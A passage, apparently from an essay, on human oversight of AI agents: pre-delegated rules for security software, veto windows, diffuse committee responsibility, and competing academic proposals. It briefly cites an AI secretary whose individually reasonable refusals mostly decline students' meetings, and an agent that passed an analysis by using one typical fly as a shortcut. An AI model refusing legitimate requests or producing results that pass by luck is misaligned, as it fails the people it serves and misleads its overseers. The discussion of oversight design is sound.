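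- **Considerations for unlisted cases:** patients' safety matters more than protecting data.
- **When to call a human:** the software wants to isolate more than 50 computers in an hour, or finds a device that is not on its list.

Suppose the group's head of security signs these rules. The analyst no longer has to judge each alert in ten seconds. Instead, she undoes wrong isolations and looks for patterns in the past week's actions. The head of security uses these patterns to revise the rules. Patterns can reveal faults that no single action shows. Baum and colleagues imagine an AI secretary that declines meetings for a professor. Each refusal has a good reason, but over a week most of the declined meetings are with students who need supervision. An analyst could similarly discover that the software isolates the pharmacies' computers every night during the backup.

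She should also check why the software acted, not only whether the result was right, because an isolation can be correct by luck. In the laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, researchers asked an agent to work out the average speed of a group of fruit flies. The agent used one fly to represent the group, and its answer was close enough to pass only because that fly happened to be typical.

Responsibility follows control more closely here than in Marta's case. According to Baum and colleagues, if the rules were sensible and the head of security reviewed them, but harm happened anyway, she owes an explanation but does not deserve blame. If she wrote the rules carelessly or never looked at the results, she may deserve blame. If the software broke sensible rules, the company that supplied it has to answer for that. Unlike the signer of Champagne and Tonkens's "blank check", she sets the conditions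 and can change them.

Stock markets already have a safeguard that doesn't rely on a person to veto each trade, which would be impossible at the speed of automated trading. In May 2010, automated trading contributed to a "flash crash", in which US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Regulators then introduced rules that automatically pause trading in a share if its price moves too far.

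Pre-delegation can also go badly wrong. The Patriot battery that shot down Nathan White's aircraft was acting on authority its crew had given it in advance. A bad rule causes the same mistake every time it applies, until somebody changes it. Nobody seems to have run an experiment comparing pre-delegated rules with veto windows in network defence, so the case for pre-delegated rules rests mainly on how little a ten-second veto achieves.

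### Hiding behind a committee

Pre-delegation can also make it harder to find anyone responsible. In a real hospital group, the security team might draft the rules, a risk committee amend them, and the board approve them in a list of twenty items. If a pharmacy then loses its connection and a patient gets the wrong drug, each group can say it relied on the others. In Marta's case, the family could at least identify her. Someone can also arrange this on purpose, as did the department head who used a committee to abolish a subject.

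Anticipatory oversight does not yet solve this problem. Baum and colleagues limit their account to a single person who delegates to AI agents, and leave out cases where several people share the decision or an institution delegates. That excludes most hospitals and power companies. They also admit that rules and reviews can become "oversight theatre", with documents that satisfy a regulator but change nothing.

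A partial remedy is for one named person to sign each rule. The signer should be able to suspend the rule, and it should expire on a set date unless the signer renews it. The record should include anyone who objected. On Kiener's view, naming one signer need not excuse the committee. The rule should also be narrow enough for the signer to predict what it will permit. "Isolate any computer that poses a risk" is too broad because it leaves almost every decision to the software. These safeguards are untested too, and a board could still pick a junior manager to sign, which would create another moral crumple zone.

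### More questions or better rules?

Chiodo and colleagues would involve the human more while the system is working. In a 2025 paper, they borrow the oracle machine from the theory of computation. An oracle machine can pause to question an outside source, which here is a human. They count only "real" questions, whose answers can affect the result in some way other than stopping the machine. A route planner that offers a driver one route to accept or reject asks no real questions, so the driver is doing only trivial monitoring. If it offers several routes and the driver picks one, it asks a single real question at the end, which is called "endpoint action". If the planner and the driver work out the trip together, step by step, it is "involved interaction".

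Some researchers recommend giving the human more than trivial monitoring where possible, because each question the machine asks shows the human something about what it is doing. But they also find that the more information the two exchange, the harder it becomes to tell whose contribution produced a harmful result. A detailed log would not remove this difficulty, because it would record the human's answers but not how those answers affected the result.

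The classification is a poor guide to veto windows because it ignores what happens if the person does nothing. Under it, a person who must approve an action and a person who can only veto it are both doing trivial monitoring if neither can change the action. The same is true of an analyst with ten seconds to respond and one with thirty minutes. Chiodo and colleagues cover reaction time separately, in their list of failures, and say that designers should consider the list and the classification together.

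| Proposal | When humans do most of their work | Who has to act | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiodo and colleagues | During the task | Designers and lawmakers | Mostly theory, with consultations with start-ups on how oversight fails |
| Passi and Singh | Before, during and after | Companies that build or use agents | Fieldwork, but no trial of the recommendations |
| Baum and colleagues | Before and after | The person delegating and the provider | Philosophical argument, with feasibility left open |

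The main disagreement is whether people can keep up with agents. Baum and colleagues argue that approving every step of an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour would defeat the purpose of having it. Passi and Singh want agents to pause at a few well-chosen points. They also doubt that advance instructions are enough, because short ones leave the agent to guess and long ones take too much effort to make delegating worthwhile. In one small experiment in the laboratory they observed, an agent did slightly worse with sparse instructions but cost more to run with detailed ones.

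Whether to involve the human more or rely on rules probably depends on how fast harm can happen. A loan officer has time to answer several questions before refusing a customer, so involving her more makes sense. A network under attack needs rules because harm can happen before a person responds. But even good rules will sometimes send a case to a human, and whoever writes them still has to decide what the software should do if that person doesn't answer.
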